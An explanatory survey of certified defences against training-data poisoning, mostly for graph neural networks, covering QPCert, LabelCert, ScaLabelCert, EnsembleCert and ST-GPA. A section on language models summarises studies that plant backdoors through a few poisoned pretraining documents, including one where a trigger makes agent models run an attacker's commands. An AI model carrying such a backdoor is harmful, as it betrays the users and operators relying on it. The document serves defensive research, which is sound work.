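# Provable robustness to data poisoning and label poisoning: the work of Stephan Günnemann's group

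## Attacks on training data and what a robustness certificate proves

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model by way of the data it learns from. Somebody changes part of the training set, and the model trained on it then makes the errors that person wanted. Stephan Günnemann's group at the Technical University of Munich works on proving limits to the damage. Such a proof, known as a certificate, covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Lukas Gosch and Yan Scholten are the group's main authors on the subject. Much of the work is joint with Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, also in Munich, whose earlier theory of how very wide graph networks learn supplied part of the mathematics. The main papers are:

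- 2023: Scholten, Günnemann and colleagues, *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, on guarantees from added noise against attacks on a finished model's input.
- 2024: Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, which introduced the method QPCert; the journal version followed in June 2025.
- October 2024: Scholten and Günnemann, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, on models that output a set of likely answers instead of a single one.
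- 2024: Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, which introduced LabelCert; the conference version followed in April 2025.
- April 2026: Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, with the methods ScaLabelCert and EnsembleCert.
- 2026: Gosch, Chen and colleagues, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, with the method ST-GPA.

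### Four ways to tamper with a graph

Most of these papers study node classification on graphs. For example, eight computer-science papers can form a graph in which each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and each node has features, here a record of the words the paper uses. A librarian has labelled one paper "databases" and another "theory", and wants to predict the topics of the other six. A graph neural network (GNN) mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbours. Training uses all eight papers, including the six without labels, and adjusts the network until it classifies the two labelled papers correctly.

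Labels are about as sparse in real benchmarks. Cora-ML, a citation graph used throughout this work, has 2,810 papers in seven topics, and Sabanayagam and colleagues trained on ten labelled papers per topic.

An attacker can spoil the librarian's results in several ways. Label poisoning, or label flipping, changes only the topic recorded for a labelled paper. Feature poisoning changes the recorded words but not the labels, so it is also called a clean-label attack. Structure poisoning adds or removes citations. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the training data and later also changes the paper that the librarian wants to classify, and the two changes together produce the error. A test-time attack, or evasion, changes only the input to a model that is already trained.

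These problems are worse on graphs, because a GNN's prediction for a node also depends on the node's neighbours. In a citation graph, an attacker can therefore change the prediction for a paper without changing that paper's words or citations.

### The evidence that poisoning works

Günnemann's group began by studying attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced the first poisoning attack meant to lower a GNN's accuracy across a whole graph. Earlier attacks had targeted one chosen node. The attacker could not see the target model and used a simpler model in its place. On the citation graph Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges (about 400) raised the error rate of a graph convolutional network (GCN, a standard simple GNN) from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation graph, changes on the same scale made two kinds of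 GNN less accurate than a plain classifier that ignored the edges.

In another experiment, with a quarter of the edges changed, Zügner and Günnemann found that the attack harmed the model during training. A GCN trained on the clean graph lost very little accuracy when run on the poisoned graph, but one trained on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean graph. A defence that only inspects the finished model's inputs would have missed the attack.

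Labels are an even easier target because there are so few of them. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) cut Cora-ML down to 93 papers in three topics, trained a GCN on 19 of them, and tried every possible single label flip. The worst flip reduced average test accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. (Later papers quote this as a drop of "over 17%", but it is 16.9 points.) The experiment had only 55 test papers and its results varied by about six points either way, but the drop is much larger than that variation. Sabanayagam and colleagues found a larger drop in the Karate Club network, a textbook graph of friendships, where one flipped label can reduce a GCN's accuracy by 50%.

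Language models are also exposed because much of their training text comes from the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor but 100 were not, even though the largest models read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the planted behaviour was simple and low-stakes, and that even larger models might respond differently.

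A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a more harmful attack. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text made models that act as software agents run an attacker's commands, and the backdoor survived later clean training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model misbehaved at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of test prompts, and smaller models did so less often. The Munich certificates cover much smaller systems, classifiers of images and of graph nodes, but the language-model results still bear on how to state a guarantee. If the number of poisoned items matters more than their share of the data, a guarantee should be stated as a number of items.

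### Why passing tests is not enough

The usual evidence for a defence is that known attacks fail against it. This is the case for filters that remove suspicious training data and for adversarial training, in which the model is trained on corrupted examples. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that both kinds of defence have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. In 2022, Günnemann and three co-authors reported that adaptive attacks could still manipulate almost every graph model they tried, including defended ones.

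Tests can also make a model look less robust than it is. Lingam and colleagues found that published label-flipping attacks had looked strong partly because the evaluations were unfair to the defender, for instance by never tuning the model's settings. After they tuned the models, the attack then considered the best did no better than random flips when it could flip 5% or 15% of the labels. They then designed new attacks up to 8 points stronger than the strongest old one.

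Researchers continue to publish defences that are tested but not proven. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) combines the detection of suspect labels with adversarial training, in an area where it reports that few defences exist. The method may well work, but the evidence for it is again a list of attacks that did not succeed.

A certificate is a statement about every attack within an attack budget, the most that the proof allows the attacker to change. For label flipping, Mohgaonkar and colleagues define the certified radius of a test point as the largest number of flips up to which its prediction cannot change. If the radius is seven, flipping any seven labels leaves the prediction unchanged. The proof does not cover an eighth flip, and if it covers only labels, it does not cover even one forged edge. The prediction may still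 be wrong, because the proof shows only that attacks within the budget cannot change it.

There are too many possible attacks to prove such a statement by trying them all. CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, has 50,000 labelled training images in ten classes. There are 450,000 ways to flip one label and about 100 billion ways to flip two, and each would need its own training run.

### A problem on two levels

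Written as mathematics, poisoning is one optimisation problem with another inside it. Let $y$ be the clean training labels, $\tilde{y}$ the labels after the attack, and $r$ the budget. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; L_{\text{att}}\big(\theta^*(\tilde{y})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{y}-y\|_0 \le r, \quad \theta^*(\tilde{y}) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\tilde{y}).$$

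Here $\|\tilde{y}-y\|_0$ is the number of changed labels, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the error that training minimises, $\theta^*$ denotes the trained model's parameters, and $L_{\text{att}}$ is the quantity the attacker wants to make small, such as the model's margin on a test paper it classifies correctly before the attack. The attacker chooses the data in the upper-level problem, and training on that data determines the model in the lower-level problem. For feature or structure poisoning, altered features or edges replace $\tilde{y}$.

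With two classes, the model outputs a score whose sign gives the class. To certify the prediction for one test point, the prover solves the attacker's problem, which is to push that score as far as possible toward the other class. Suppose the score after clean training is +0.8. If the lowest score that any permitted poisoning can produce is +0.1, the sign never changes and the prediction is certified. If the lowest score is −0.2, the poisoned labels that produce it are a working attack.

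In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann formulated the same two-level problem and solved it approximately. They traced how small changes to the graph would affect the model through the training run, then altered one edge at a time. An approximate solution is enough for an attacker, who needs only one harmful dataset, whereas a prover who misses the worst dataset has certified something false. A proof can still use an approximation, but only one that errs towards overestimating the attacker.

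Certifying a fixed model against a test-time attack means determining whether any permitted change to one input alters the output. Answering this exactly is already NP-hard, so no known method keeps the running time manageable in the worst case. Under poisoning, the parameters change with each candidate dataset, so the proof has to account for the whole of training. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues note that two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, and neural network training is far from linear.

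One response is to follow an ordinary training run and bound, step by step, how far poisoning can push the parameters. Mohgaonkar and colleagues object that within a few steps such bounds become too loose to prove anything, especially when there are many classes. The group's main methods avoid analysing an ordinary training run directly. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives a tractable description of how very wide networks train. Partition aggregation trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Randomized smoothing adds random noise that masks small changes.

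### Kinds of certificate

An exact certificate gives a prediction's true worst-case robustness, while an incomplete one gives a lower bound. If a prediction withstands up to seven label flips, an exact certificate returns seven, but an incomplete one might return three. The lower bound may be enough for protecting a single prediction, but it can make comparisons between models misleading because it can be tight for one architecture and loose for another. One of the main reasons Sabanayagam and colleagues sought an exact method was to rank GNN designs by their worst-case robustness.

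White-box certificates use the inner workings of a model, whereas black-box certificates use only its outputs. QPCert is white-box because it uses the particular network's NTK. The standard voting certificate is black-box because it only counts votes and assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any voter's output. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues surveyed the field and found white-box poisoning certificates for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes classifiers, but none for neural networks.

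A certificate's guarantee can be deterministic or probabilistic. A certificate based on counting votes is deterministic because it holds without exception. One that estimates the effect of noise from a finite number of random draws is probabilistic, with a small stated chance of being wrong, perhaps one in a thousand. LabelCert's guarantee is deterministic for an infinitely wide network and holds with high probability for a finite network that is wide enough.

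An example with two test papers and a budget of one label flip shows how sample-wise and collective certificates differ. Suppose that flipping label 1 changes the prediction for paper A, and flipping label 2 changes the prediction for paper B. A sample-wise certificate assumes that the attacker can poison the data differently for each test paper, so neither prediction can be certified. A collective certificate assumes one poisoned dataset for the whole test set, so the attacker can change only one of the two predictions.

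The collective certificate is closer to practice than the sample-wise one, because developers usually train a model once and then use it many times. The two can also give very different results. Sabanayagam and colleagues let the attacker flip 20% of the labels on Cora-MLb, a version of Cora-ML with only its two largest topics. Their sample-wise certificate covered no predictions for any GNN, while their collective certificate covered more than 40% for every GNN they plotted.

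### Reading a certified-accuracy curve

Papers in this field report most of their results as curves, with the attack budget on the horizontal axis and usually certified accuracy on the vertical axis. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and that the certificate proves robust at a given budget. It equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and can only stay level or fall as the budget grows.

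Cora-MLb has 20 training labels, so each 5% step along the axis of its sample-wise curves is one more flipped label. At one flip, APPNP, a GNN that spreads its predictions along the links, has a certified accuracy of 79.1%. GraphSAGE, another GNN, has 52.8%, and an MLP, a plain neural network that ignores the links, has 22.7%. For each of the other 77% of papers, the MLP is either already wrong or would change its prediction under some single flip. That flip may differ from paper to paper, so one poisoned dataset would not necessarily make the MLP wrong on all of them. By four flips, none of the models' predictions can be certified.

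Some curves show the certified ratio, the share of predictions proved robust whether or not they are correct. These curves start at 100% because predictions don't change without an attack. A bad model can still have a high certified ratio. For example, a classifier that gives every paper the same topic, whatever its training data, has a ratio of 100% at every budget.

A curve also shows how large a budget the model withstands at a given accuracy. For partition aggregation on CIFAR-10, Gosch, Chen and colleagues cite an ensemble of 1,000 models that keeps a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels, a little under 0.8% of the training set. That certificate is incomplete, so the curve is only a lower bound on the ensemble's robustness. When one of two such curves is lower, its model may be less robust, or its certificate may only be looser.

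## Proofs for very wide neural networks

A formula gives the result of training an infinitely wide network on any dataset. Günnemann's group has used it to build three certificates. QPCert covers changed features, while LabelCert and ScaLabelCert cover flipped labels.

### Training as a support vector machine

The formula rests on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Take a network with parameters $\theta$ that outputs the score $f_\theta(x_i)$ for data point $i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$ lists how much that score moves when each parameter moves a little. The NTK compares two such lists, averaged over random starting values of the parameters:

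$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\rangle\big].$$

If $Q_{ij}$ is large, a training step that raises the score of point $i$ also raises the score of point $j$. In a network of ordinary size, the gradients change during training, and so does this measure of similarity. At infinite width it stays constant, so the initial kernel describes the whole training run.

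In a graph network the kernel also depends on the links. A simple case is SGC, a GCN without non-linear activation functions. With one hidden layer, its $Q_{ij}$ is, up to a constant factor, the inner product of the features of papers $i$ and $j$ after two rounds of mixing with their neighbours' features.

In 2021 Yilan Chen and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the NTK as its kernel. The soft-margin loss penalises a labelled point unless its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Gosch and colleagues extended the result to graph networks by showing that their kernels stay constant too. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the SVM gives each of the $m$ labelled points a weight $\alpha_i$ by solving

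$$\min_{0 \le \alpha_i \le C} \; -\sum_i \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij},$$

and it scores a test point $t$ by $p_t = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$. Each labelled point therefore votes for its own label, with a strength that depends on its weight and on its similarity to the test point. Suppose that the librarian's "databases" paper has similarity 0.9 to an unlabelled paper, the "theory" paper has similarity 0.3, and both weights are 1. The score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the prediction is "databases". The constant $C$ caps the weight of any one label, so a small $C$ means strong regularisation.

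Real networks have a finite width $w$. Their scores differ from the SVM's by at most an unknown constant times $\ln(w)/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. This ratio shrinks slowly, from about 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a width of one million. Sabanayagam and colleagues worked out how the bound depends on depth and activation function, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet compute it for a given network, because the theory gives only growth rates. The gap matters most when a certified score is close to zero. If the worst poisoning leaves the SVM's score at +0.1 and the real network's score can differ by 0.15, that score could be negative, so the proof does not cover the real network. The group's experiments with these three methods all use the infinite-width kernel, so their results are for an idealised network.

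### Replacing the training run with constraints

The SVM's training problem is convex, and its solutions are exactly those that satisfy a fixed list of conditions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Under these conditions, a labelled point's score on its correct side is at least 1 if its weight is 0, at most 1 if its weight is $C$, and exactly 1 if its weight is in between. The prover can replace the lower-level problem, "train on the poisoned data", with these conditions as constraints in the attacker's problem without changing the solutions.

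The three states are encoded with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each variable needs a constant large enough not to exclude any valid solution. If the constant is too small, the program would exclude some poisoned datasets and could certify a prediction that an attacker can change. For two-level problems in general, checking that a constant is large enough is at least as hard as solving the problem. Here the weights cannot exceed $C$ and the kernel entries have known limits, so a safe value can be computed by simple addition.

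Once linear constraints also replace the remaining products of unknowns, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. The program minimises the test point's score, signed so that the clean prediction is positive. If the minimum is above zero, no permitted poisoning changes the prediction. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of switches, which grows with the number of labels, so the group began with graphs, where labels are scarce.

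### Changed features and backdoors

In QPCert, the attacker can shift the features of certain papers, each by at most $\delta$. The labels stay fixed but the kernel changes, so the problem contains products $\alpha_j \tilde{Q}_{ij}$ of two continuous unknowns, which linear constraints cannot represent exactly.

Gosch and colleagues instead bound each kernel entry. Features enter the kernel only through inner products. If the attacker can shift every feature of paper $i$ by up to $\delta$, its inner product with an untouched paper $j$ changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of $j$'s features. Using these limits in the kernel formula gives a lower and an upper bound for each entry, and the program lets $\tilde{Q}_{ij}$ in the product $\alpha_j \tilde{Q}_{ij}$ take any value between them. For backdoor attacks, the only change is that the entries for the test paper get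 wider bounds, because the attacker can alter that paper too.

The relaxation makes the attacker stronger than a real one. Suppose one shift would raise a paper's similarity to labelled paper A from 0.5 to 0.6, and another would lower its similarity to labelled paper B from 0.5 to 0.4. The program allows both changes at once, even if no single shift achieves both. A positive minimum still proves robustness, but a negative one may not correspond to any real attack, so QPCert is incomplete.

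On two-class versions of Cora-ML and of WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, QPCert still certified some predictions when the attacker could shift the features of every labelled node. Most earlier certificates cover an attacker who can completely rewrite each item they control, and would certify nothing here because no trustworthy labelled node would be left. Every GNN had a higher certified accuracy than the MLP.

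In another setting, the attacker can change only unlabelled papers. This doesn't affect the MLP's training, because an MLP learns only from labelled papers. On two-class Cora-ML, with 10% of the unlabelled papers open to attack, nearly all the GNNs still beat the MLP for shifts of up to 0.1. On the full seven-class graph, with 5% open to attack, only SGC did.

To see how loose QPCert is, Gosch and colleagues ran an attack that traces the effect of feature changes through training. The attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and the certificate gives a lower one. On synthetic graphs the two bounds were close for small $\delta$ and moved apart as $\delta$ grew, so low certified accuracy at large $\delta$ may be due to a loose proof rather than a weak network. SGC did especially well, but the bounds on kernel entries are tighter for networks with linear activations, which the authors suspect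 may explain its lead.

### Flipped labels

Label flips leave the kernel alone, because it depends only on features and links. The unknowns are the poisoned labels $\tilde{y}_i$, each +1 or −1, and the weights $\alpha_i$. Their product $z_i = \alpha_i \tilde{y}_i$ can only be $\alpha_i$ or $-\alpha_i$, and linear constraints can express that choice exactly:

$$0 \le \alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde{y}_i), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde{y}_i).$$

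Setting $\tilde{y}_i = 1$ forces $z_i = \alpha_i$, and setting $\tilde{y}_i = -1$ forces $z_i = -\alpha_i$. The same method handles the other products in the training conditions. LabelCert therefore makes no approximation other than assuming infinite width. When its minimum is negative, the solver has found a working attack. The collective version adds a binary variable for each test paper to record whether that paper's prediction changed, then maximises the number of changes under a single set of poisoned labels.

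The sample-wise results on two-class Cora-ML, described earlier, put APPNP far ahead of GraphSAGE and the MLP at one flip. For the collective certificate, Sabanayagam and colleagues used random samples of 50 test papers from the same graph and found these certified ratios:

| Flipped labels (of 20) | GCN | SGC | APPNP | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 86.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 (10%) | 55.6% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 44.0% |
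| 3 (15%) | 46.8% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 (20%) | 43.6% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| 5 (25%) | 43.6% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 37.6% |
| 6 (30%) | 41.6% | 42.0% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| 10 (50%) | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 17.2% |

The GCN drops about 31 points with the second flip, but only about five from three flips to six. This plateau is even flatter on Polblogs, a network of political blogs without node features, where the GCN stays at 42.0% from three flips to six. Sabanayagam and colleagues produced a plateau by adding links to synthetic graphs, but an MLP also levelled off on such data, so the graph cannot be the whole explanation. They leave the cause open. One conjecture is that a few flips are enough to push nearly all predictions into one class. Test papers already in that class would keep their predictions. With two classes, that would leave a little under half unchanged, which would fit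 the numbers.

The guarantees shrink quickly with more classes. On the six-class Citeseer graph, with 120 labels, a GCN that classified 66% of test papers correctly had a certified accuracy of 10.7% against one flipped label and 0% against two. SGC classified 65.3% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.3% against one flipped label.

Computation time also rises. A collective certificate for two-class Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and in rare cases up to three days. The exact sample-wise method was too slow for seven-class Cora-ML, and the looser version used instead needed about 20 minutes per paper. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say LabelCert is practical only up to a few hundred labelled points.

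### Which graph networks are more robust

No architecture did best in every setting. On two-class Citeseer with one label flipped, a GCN with skip connections, which feed the original features back into later layers, had a collective certified ratio of 81.2%, compared with 65.6% for the plain GCN. GraphSAGE and GIN had the lowest certified accuracies of any GNN under QPCert, but the two best average ranks against label flips on two-class Citeseer.

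Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that linear activations are as good as or better than the usual ReLU, because SGC had a better average rank than the GCN on all three datasets for which they tabulate ranks. On Citeseer the two differed only slightly, with average ranks of 6.71 for SGC and 7.0 for the GCN among eight models. Adding layers to networks with skip connections had little effect or made them less robust.

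The clearest pattern is that links help against weak attacks and can hurt against strong ones. In the table above, the MLP is the least robust model against one to six flips and the most robust against ten. Feature poisoning shows a similar reversal on synthetic graphs, where more links raised a GCN's certified accuracy against small shifts and lowered it considerably against large ones.

These rankings are noisy. At two flips on Cora-ML, SGC leads the GCN by 7.6 points, but each model's result varies by about ten points over five random repetitions. LabelCert finds the exact worst case in each repetition, but five repetitions give only an estimate of the average over all possible choices of labels and test papers.

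### Scaling to 50,000 labels

ScaLabelCert removes the expensive part of LabelCert by regularising very strongly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues choose $C$ so small that

$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1.$$

Under this condition, raising any weight $\alpha_i$ never worsens the SVM's training objective, whatever the labels are, so every weight ends up at its cap, $C$. Flipping labels therefore does not change the weights, and the prover does not need to model retraining. The prediction reduces to the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$, a vote in which each training point's label counts in proportion to that point's similarity to the test point.

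The best attack on such a vote flips the labels that contribute most to the predicted class, because no set of $k$ labels has a larger combined contribution than the top $k$. Suppose that six training labels contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, for a total of 1.2. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the largest lowers the total by 1.0, to 0.2, and the prediction stays the same. Flipping the next largest as well lowers the total by another 0.8, to −0.6, and the prediction changes. No other single flip lowers the total by more than the first, so the minimum is two flips and the certified radius is one. The attack is easy to find, since most of the computation is sorting the labels by contribution.

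With more than two classes, the prover computes how many label flips each rival class needs to overtake the predicted one. Changing a training point's label from the predicted class to the rival narrows the gap by twice that point's similarity, while changing it from a third class to the rival narrows the gap by the similarity itself. The smallest count over all rivals is the exact number of flips needed to change the prediction. If another class takes the lead before the rival does, that class needs no more flips than the rival, so the minimum already accounts for it.

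On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert gave non-trivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, with a single model trained on all the data. The original evaluation of partition aggregation certified no test image beyond 500 flips. But the CIFAR-10 model is simple. Mohgaonkar and colleagues extracted image features with SimCLR, which learns without labels, and fed them to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. The kernel of such a network is essentially an inner product, so with all weights equal, the classifier compares each test image with the average features of each class, which change little when a few labels are flipped because each average covers 5,000 images.

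Strong regularisation could make the model less accurate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues grant that their choice of $C$ may not be the best for clean accuracy, but say that performance "remains competitive". They plot accuracy on CIFAR-10 across a range of $C$, for ensembles and for single models with training sets of several sizes. Accuracy is flat wherever the condition on $C$ holds, but the theorem already guarantees this, so the evidence for their claim is the comparison with larger values of $C$. They skipped this test on MNIST's handwritten digits because the condition there allows $C$ to be on the order of 100, which hardly restricts it.

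They also certify networks trained on a regularised squared error, where the score is a weighted sum of the labels without any condition on $C$. The greedy attack works there too, but computing the weights requires the similarity of every pair of training images, which is 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10. Without partitioning, they used this version only to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. A single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the budget where the best ensemble's fell to zero.

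### Bounding the training of finite networks

A group at Imperial College London certifies finite networks by following training step by step. Philip Sosnin and colleagues published the approach in 2024, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a general framework. At each step, they compute a region that contains every parameter value the attacker could have caused. After the last step, they run the test input through the network with all those values at once. If the predicted class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score, the prediction is certified.

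This method applies to a particular network with its actual starting values and training settings, and it needs neither infinite width nor an ensemble. It covers small changes to features and labels, and attackers who insert a few arbitrary data points. Its weakness is that errors accumulate during training. Suppose poisoning can move a parameter by 0.01 in the first step. The next gradient depends on both that uncertain parameter and the poisoned data, so its range is wider, and the region of possible parameters keeps growing. The 2025 framework can use mixed-integer programming to get tighter regions than simple intervals give, but the certificate remains incomplete.

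Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared ScaLabelCert with the original method on CIFAR-10, using the same SimCLR features and training a finite linear layer for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert had the higher certified accuracy in every setting they tried. They did not test the newer mixed-integer bounds, and the two certificates cover different models, one finite and one infinitely wide. For guarantees on finite networks inside a voting ensemble, they used the Imperial method, although the computation it requires limited them to CIFAR-10 and a small number of partitions.

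## Guarantees from voting among models trained on separate data

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced partition aggregation in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021). No two of the voting models train on the same item, so one flipped label can change at most one vote. The proof does not depend on how the models learn, so the method works with any kind of model.

### The vote margin

Suppose that 80 models vote on a paper's topic, with 50 votes for "databases", 20 for "theory" and 10 for "graphics". The attacker does best by turning "databases" votes into "theory" votes, since each such change narrows the gap of 30 by two. After 15 flips the count is 35 to 35. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. If "databases" is class 1 and "theory" is class 2, the prediction survives 15 flips and a sixteenth may change it. If the numbers are the other way round, "theory" wins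 the tie and the certificate is only 14. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the prediction withstands

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips, where $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

A safe rule for splitting the data computes each image's partition from the image itself, for example from the sum of its pixel values. If the defender instead cut a list of images into 80 equal pieces, an attacker could insert one image at the top, shift all the others along and alter every partition. Under the safe rule, changing an image can move it to another partition, so the change counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. Training also has to be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, or a model could change its vote without any poisoning. If the attacker can only flip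 labels, the images can be trusted, so all the models can share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images.

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 certified nothing beyond 500 label flips. Adding models raises this cap but leaves less data for each, and with 1,000 models each has only 50 labelled images.

### Using what is known about each model

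EnsembleCert, the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, calculates, for each model and each class, how many labels in that model's partition an attacker must flip to make the model predict that class. This calculation replaces the assumption that one flip can change any model's vote.

The difference can be large. Suppose that ten models vote 7 to 3, ties go to the leader, and changing any one model's vote takes 20 flips. Counting votes alone certifies robustness to 2 flips, because two changed votes produce a 5–5 tie. But the attacker must change three votes, which takes 60 flips, so the prediction withstands 59.

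In practice, models differ in how many flips it takes to change their votes, and the attack that needs the fewest flips is not always the obvious one. Suppose that two models vote for the leader, and moving either one to the rival class takes 30 flips, while moving it to a third class takes 8. Moving one model to the rival narrows the gap by two votes and takes 30 flips, but moving both to the third class narrows it by the same amount and takes only 16. The attacker has to pick one option for each model so that the gap closes with the fewest flips in total. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, and because each choice narrows the gap by only zero, one or two votes, standard dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of models. The prover repeats the calculation for each rival, takes the smallest total and subtracts one.

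For very wide networks, ScaLabelCert computes how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a model's prediction. With more than two classes, finding the exact minimum number of flips that changes the prediction to a particular class is NP-hard, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. Certificates based on the two bounds almost coincide in their plots.

On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised networks trained on squared error, the median correctly classified test image withstood 219 label flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. EnsembleCert's advantage over plain vote counting shrinks as the number of partitions grows, because a single flip can often change a model trained on very few labels.

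These results suggest that strong guarantees may not require heavy partitioning. Splitting the data raises the limit on what vote counting can prove, but it can also make the ensemble itself less robust. This is consistent with the ScaLabelCert tests, in which single models did better than ensembles.

The doubt applies mainly to models that are already robust. With very weak regularisation, the median on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. For the support vector machines that ScaLabelCert certifies, it hardly changed with the number of partitions. The question is still open for ordinary finite networks, because the available methods give only loose bounds on how much poisoning it takes to change each model's vote. Even with loose bounds from the Imperial College method, EnsembleCert proved much more robustness than vote counting did for small ensembles of finite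 linear models.

### Why graphs are hard to split

Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that plain partitioning fails on graphs. Splitting Cora-ML's 843 training labels among 80 models leaves each with about ten labels for seven topics. An ensemble of GCNs trained this way was about 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 partitions, accuracy fell to just over 20%.

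Splitting the edges into more than about 30 partitions made the GCN ensemble less accurate than an MLP, even without an attack. The MLP uses no edges, so structure poisoning cannot affect it, and it classifies 74.0% of Cora-ML's test papers correctly. A structure certificate is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than that.

Their method, ST-GPA, makes up for the missing data by self-training, which means that each model generates extra training data from its own partition. For label poisoning, every model gets all the features and edges but only its share of the labels. It first spreads those labels along the edges by repeating the step

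$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde{A} S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) Y.$$

Here $Y$ holds the known labels, $\tilde{A}$ is a normalised table of edges, and each row of $S$ holds one paper's scores for the topics. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a paper's new scores come mostly from its neighbours. Once the scores converge, the 50 highest-scoring papers for each topic get that topic as a pseudo-label. A GNN trained on the enlarged set adds another 50 pseudo-labels per topic, and the final GNN trains on all of these labels. Spreading the labels before training a GNN generally worked best, since spreading requires no training and ten labels are too few to train a GNN well.

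For structure poisoning, every model gets all the labels and features but only its share of the edges. When Cora-ML is split into 800 partitions, each model gets about ten edges for 2,810 papers. A first GNN predicts each paper's topic. ST-GPA then adds pseudo-edges between the pairs of papers that this GNN most confidently places in the same topic. It adds up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph contains. A second GNN trains on the result. To handle label and structure poisoning together, ST-GPA splits both labels and edges, then generates pseudo-edges followed by pseudo-labels.

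Self-training doesn't weaken the proof. A poisoned label may produce hundreds of bad pseudo-labels, but they all stay within one partition and can change only one vote. The attacker must also be unable to manipulate the assignment to partitions, so ST-GPA bases it on features. It assigns each label by hashing the labelled paper's features into a fixed number. For an edge, it joins the two papers' features in both orders, hashes each version and adds the results, so the order of the papers makes no difference. An attacker who cannot change features therefore cannot move existing items between partitions.

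### How much self-training helps on graphs

Gosch and colleagues compared three kinds of GNN and report accuracies of around 80% with split labels, 76% with split edges and 67% with both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the attack budget grew. Self-training raised the certified accuracy of a graph transformer, a newer kind of graph model, from about 20% to over 70% in a test with 40 label partitions of Cora-ML.

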